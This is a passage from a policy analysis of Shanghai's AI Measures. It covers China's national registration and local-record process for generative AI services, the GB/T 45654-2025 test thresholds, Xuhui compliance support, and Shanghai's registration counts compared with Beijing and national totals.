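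There is also no known payment under the Measures for the laboratory's frontier risk work. The only safety-related spending plausibly connected to the Measures is the 2 million yuan for traceability and detection, and the only evidence for that connection is the overlap with measure 1 and a few letters in the project numbers.

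## Shanghai models registered under the national rules

The city's tests were voluntary, but developers must register a chatbot with the national internet regulator before they can lawfully open it to the Chinese public. Shanghai's cyberspace office publishes a running total of the services that complete this registration (备案). The total is the clearest number connected with the city's large models, though the registration requirement would exist without the Measures.

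### The national duty

Seven national bodies issued interim rules on generative AI services, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, on 10 July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August, about two months before the five Shanghai authorities signed the Measures. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

Some companies reacted before the rules took effect. On 31 July a large app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to the law firm Han Kun in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

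In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who guide companies through registration and found that in practice the requirement generally applies to all public chatbots and image generators. Companies usually file the algorithm first, which is largely a formality. They then register the model, a separate and much harder process that Article 17 does not describe.

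### From self-assessment to registration number

The steps below come from a Guangzhou government guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Shanghai ranks as a province, so its cyberspace office acts as the provincial regulator.

1. The developer notifies the provincial regulator and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own model and writes a security report. It also prepares a user agreement, a privacy policy, rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
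3. It submits all this with two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters and one without. Officials can therefore see how the model behaves when the filters are off.
4. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the developer revises it and applies again.
5. The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, repeats the review. It then issues a number or sends the developer back to the start.

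Once the service is running, its provider must display the model's name and number prominently or on the product page. It must also label AI-generated content (财联社, *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set out the numerical tests since 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

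| Subject of the check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
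| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions therefore just passes. With samples of 300, it must also refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The permitted questions include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything close to politics.

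The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as the prefix GB/T indicates, but its introduction states that it supports registration work. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers are competing with one another and replace their models quickly. Most of Shanghai's registered services completed registration before the standard took effect or within two months afterward. They may still have faced similar tests, since the standard was based on a technical document from February 2024.

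At least five Shanghai organisations helped draft the standard, including MiniMax, Fudan University and the chip company Enflame. Under Measure 2, the city promised to support such work, but there is no evidence that its support led to their involvement.

### The local record

An application that directly calls a registered model needs only a local record (登记). For example, a Shanghai travel company that runs its website chatbot on someone else's registered model applies to the city's regulator and receives a launch number. It does not have to submit a security assessment report.

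Shanghai had 253 local records on 8 October 2026, according to 证券时报's *上海市新增13款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*. English reports can confuse local records with full registrations. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026), published in August, almost certainly gives the number of local records. The city had 196 local records at the end of June and added 4 in mid-July and 11 on 3 August, for a total of 211. It had 187 full registrations a week earlier.

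### Cost, delay and political content

The main complaint about registration is that it works like a licence. In the system's first year, scholars disagreed about whether it did. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account. Officials test a model before launch and can send it back for several rounds of adjustment. No company formally fails, but the process can take a long time. The lawyers interviewed also said that procedures kept changing, so one company's experience was a poor guide for the next. Some developers might respond by selling only to businesses or by launching abroad first.

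The paperwork alone is considerable for a small team. Under the standard's reference methods, a developer updates its library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week and its question banks every month.

Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to concentrate on forbidden content. The later standard is consistent with that. It lists 31 kinds of risk, and the first eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values". These include subversion and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. At least 400 of the 2,000 test questions must be about these eight. The other 23 concern discrimination, commercial violations, individual rights, and accuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. None of the 31 is about a model escaping its operators' control, and the list does not single out help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A registration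 number is therefore weak evidence of whether a model poses the severe risks that Shanghai AI Laboratory studies.

In response, the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, pledged in August 2024 to streamline registration and reduce companies' compliance costs. The local record exempts many applications from the security report. The national total rose from 190 in August 2024 to 1,245 at the end of October 2026, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), so registration has not stopped companies from launching services. It is harder to tell whether registration has become quicker, because the regulator publishes only successful applications and a faster flow of approvals could just mean more applicants.

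### What measure 10 added

In Measure 10, the city promised contact and guidance to help providers through this process "according to regulations". The measure contains no exemption, and the city could hardly have granted one, because the national regulator issues the registration numbers.

The best example of this help is the compliance guidance centre for large models in the Xuhui cluster. Ding Wanxing (丁婉星, 2024) reported in Wenhui Daily that the cluster's operator and the city's cyberspace office set it up, and that it was the only one in Shanghai at the time. The centre trains companies in algorithm filing and explains policies and compliance requirements. This is close to what measure 10 describes, since the cyberspace office signed the Measures and runs the city's part of registration.

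Xuhui district also budgeted 1.25 million yuan for outside specialists to help its model companies. The tender, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025), covers training, coaching for registrations and local records, and regular safety tests of companies' algorithms until the end of September 2026. The district says it wants every company that should register to do so. However, the tender cites Xuhui's own AI policy as its basis. It is unclear who won the contract or how many companies they helped.

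Measure 10 also called for new forms of supervision inside the clusters, but no such experiment has come to light. The closest example is a September 2026 plan from the Shanghai office of the national financial regulator, which 证券时报 also reported. The office wants Shanghai to join a national pilot in which financial institutions gradually introduce models that deal directly with customers, under controlled conditions and in step with registration and local records. However, the pilot would cover the financial industry rather than a cluster, and the office was not one of the bodies that issued the Measures.

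### The count and some of the services

| Date | Registered services in Shanghai | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 60 | STCSM |
| End of 2025 | 137 | STCSM |
| 27 July 2026 | 187 | Yicai |
| 9 September 2026 | 205 | Jiemian News |
| 11 November 2026 | 213 | 财联社 |

STCSM's two figures come from its annual reports, which give no exact day. The later figures all originate from the city cyberspace office. They count services, not companies, and one company can register several. They are also cumulative, so the 213 may include services that have since closed.

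SenseTime's SenseNova (日日新), MiniMax's ABAB and Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern family were among the first eight models registered nationwide, Sun Yun (孙云, 2023) reported in Xinmin Evening News on 25 October 2023. They must have been registered between 15 August, when the national rules took effect, and 25 October.

All three are families of general-purpose models, and their developers have since released newer versions. In 2025 SenseTime released SenseNova V6, which reasons over images as well as text, and MiniMax published open models that accept very long inputs. StepFun, another Xuhui developer, released its Step-3 foundation model the same year. STCSM lists Step-3 among the year's achievements, but no registration date was found for StepFun's models.

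Apple's service is a different kind of product, a set of AI functions that run on the user's own device. On 15 July 2026 the national regulator announced the registration of seven services that run on phones, including "Apple智能" (Apple Intelligence). Shanghai added two services to its list the same day, bringing its total to 171, Securities Times reported. One of the two was Apple's, according to a Yicai headline. By 9 November the registration also covered Apple's tablets and laptops, according to another headline that appears beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

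### Registration as a condition for support

In March 2025 the Economy and Informatization Commission invited companies to apply for a list of recommended suppliers of computing power, model applications and corpora (*上海市经济信息化委关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知*, 2025). Companies offering model applications could apply only if the model concerned had completed registration, and the commission asked for proof of registration in Shanghai on the form. It said the list would be an "important reference" for that year's computing, model and corpus vouchers.

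A supplier on the list might therefore attract customers who hope for a voucher more easily. The notice does not explain how much the list matters, or whether buying from an unlisted supplier rules out a subsidy.

In June 2026, national financial regulators told banks and insurers that any generative model they bring in from outside must be registered. A developer that wants to sell to a Shanghai bank now has a reason to register even if it never applies for city money.

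### What the count proves

The count shows that many developers in Shanghai have brought services through a demanding national process, but it is much weaker evidence that the Measures helped them. The duty to register was only two months old when the authorities signed the notice, so registrations were bound to rise from almost nothing in every Chinese city with an AI industry.

Beijing had 325 registered services on 28 October 2026, about 26% of the national total, according to 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Shanghai had 207 at that point, about 17%. Shanghai's count rose by 22% between early July and the end of October, less than the 26% rise in the national total from the end of June. Four months is a short period, and Beijing has its own support policies, so neither comparison isolates the effect of Shanghai's. They do show that many developers registered without the Measures.

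The pace within Shanghai does not help the case for the Measures either. The city added about 6.4 services a month in 2025, the last year in the notice's title, and about 7.3 a month in 2026 up to 11 November. Newer subsidies may have kept the pace up, but so may better models and growing demand.

Companies must register whether or not they have received public money. Apple, for example, is on the list because it wanted to offer its service in China. A fairer test of the measures would compare companies that received support with similar ones that did not, but outsiders cannot do this without a list of subsidy recipients.

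In May 2025 a representative of the Xuhui centre said it had helped produce 43 registered models, roughly 61% of the city's total, China Securities Journal reported. The centre's guidance may well have saved companies time, but SenseTime, MiniMax and Shanghai AI Laboratory were already in Xuhui and had registered models by the autumn of 2023, when the centre had barely opened. If the 43 include those early models, the representative credited the centre with work it did not do.

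The city's figure for AI output has the same weakness. Shanghai's 394 larger AI companies produced more than 637 billion yuan in 2025, up 39.5% from an implied total of about 457 billion in 2024, according to *Advancing AI as a “Nascent Industry”* (2026), an Outlook Weekly article reprinted by Fudan University. The total probably includes makers of chips and robots, which had other reasons to grow, and the article gives no separate figure for large models.

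The quarterly pattern raises a further doubt. LINE TODAY reported an "industry scale" of 435.49 billion yuan for the same number of companies in the first three quarters. If both figures measure the same thing, the companies produced more than 200 billion yuan in the last quarter, after averaging 145 billion a quarter in the first three. Output may have risen sharply, or the statisticians may have counted differently. Either way, a 10% rent subsidy cannot explain much of a rise of 180 billion yuan.
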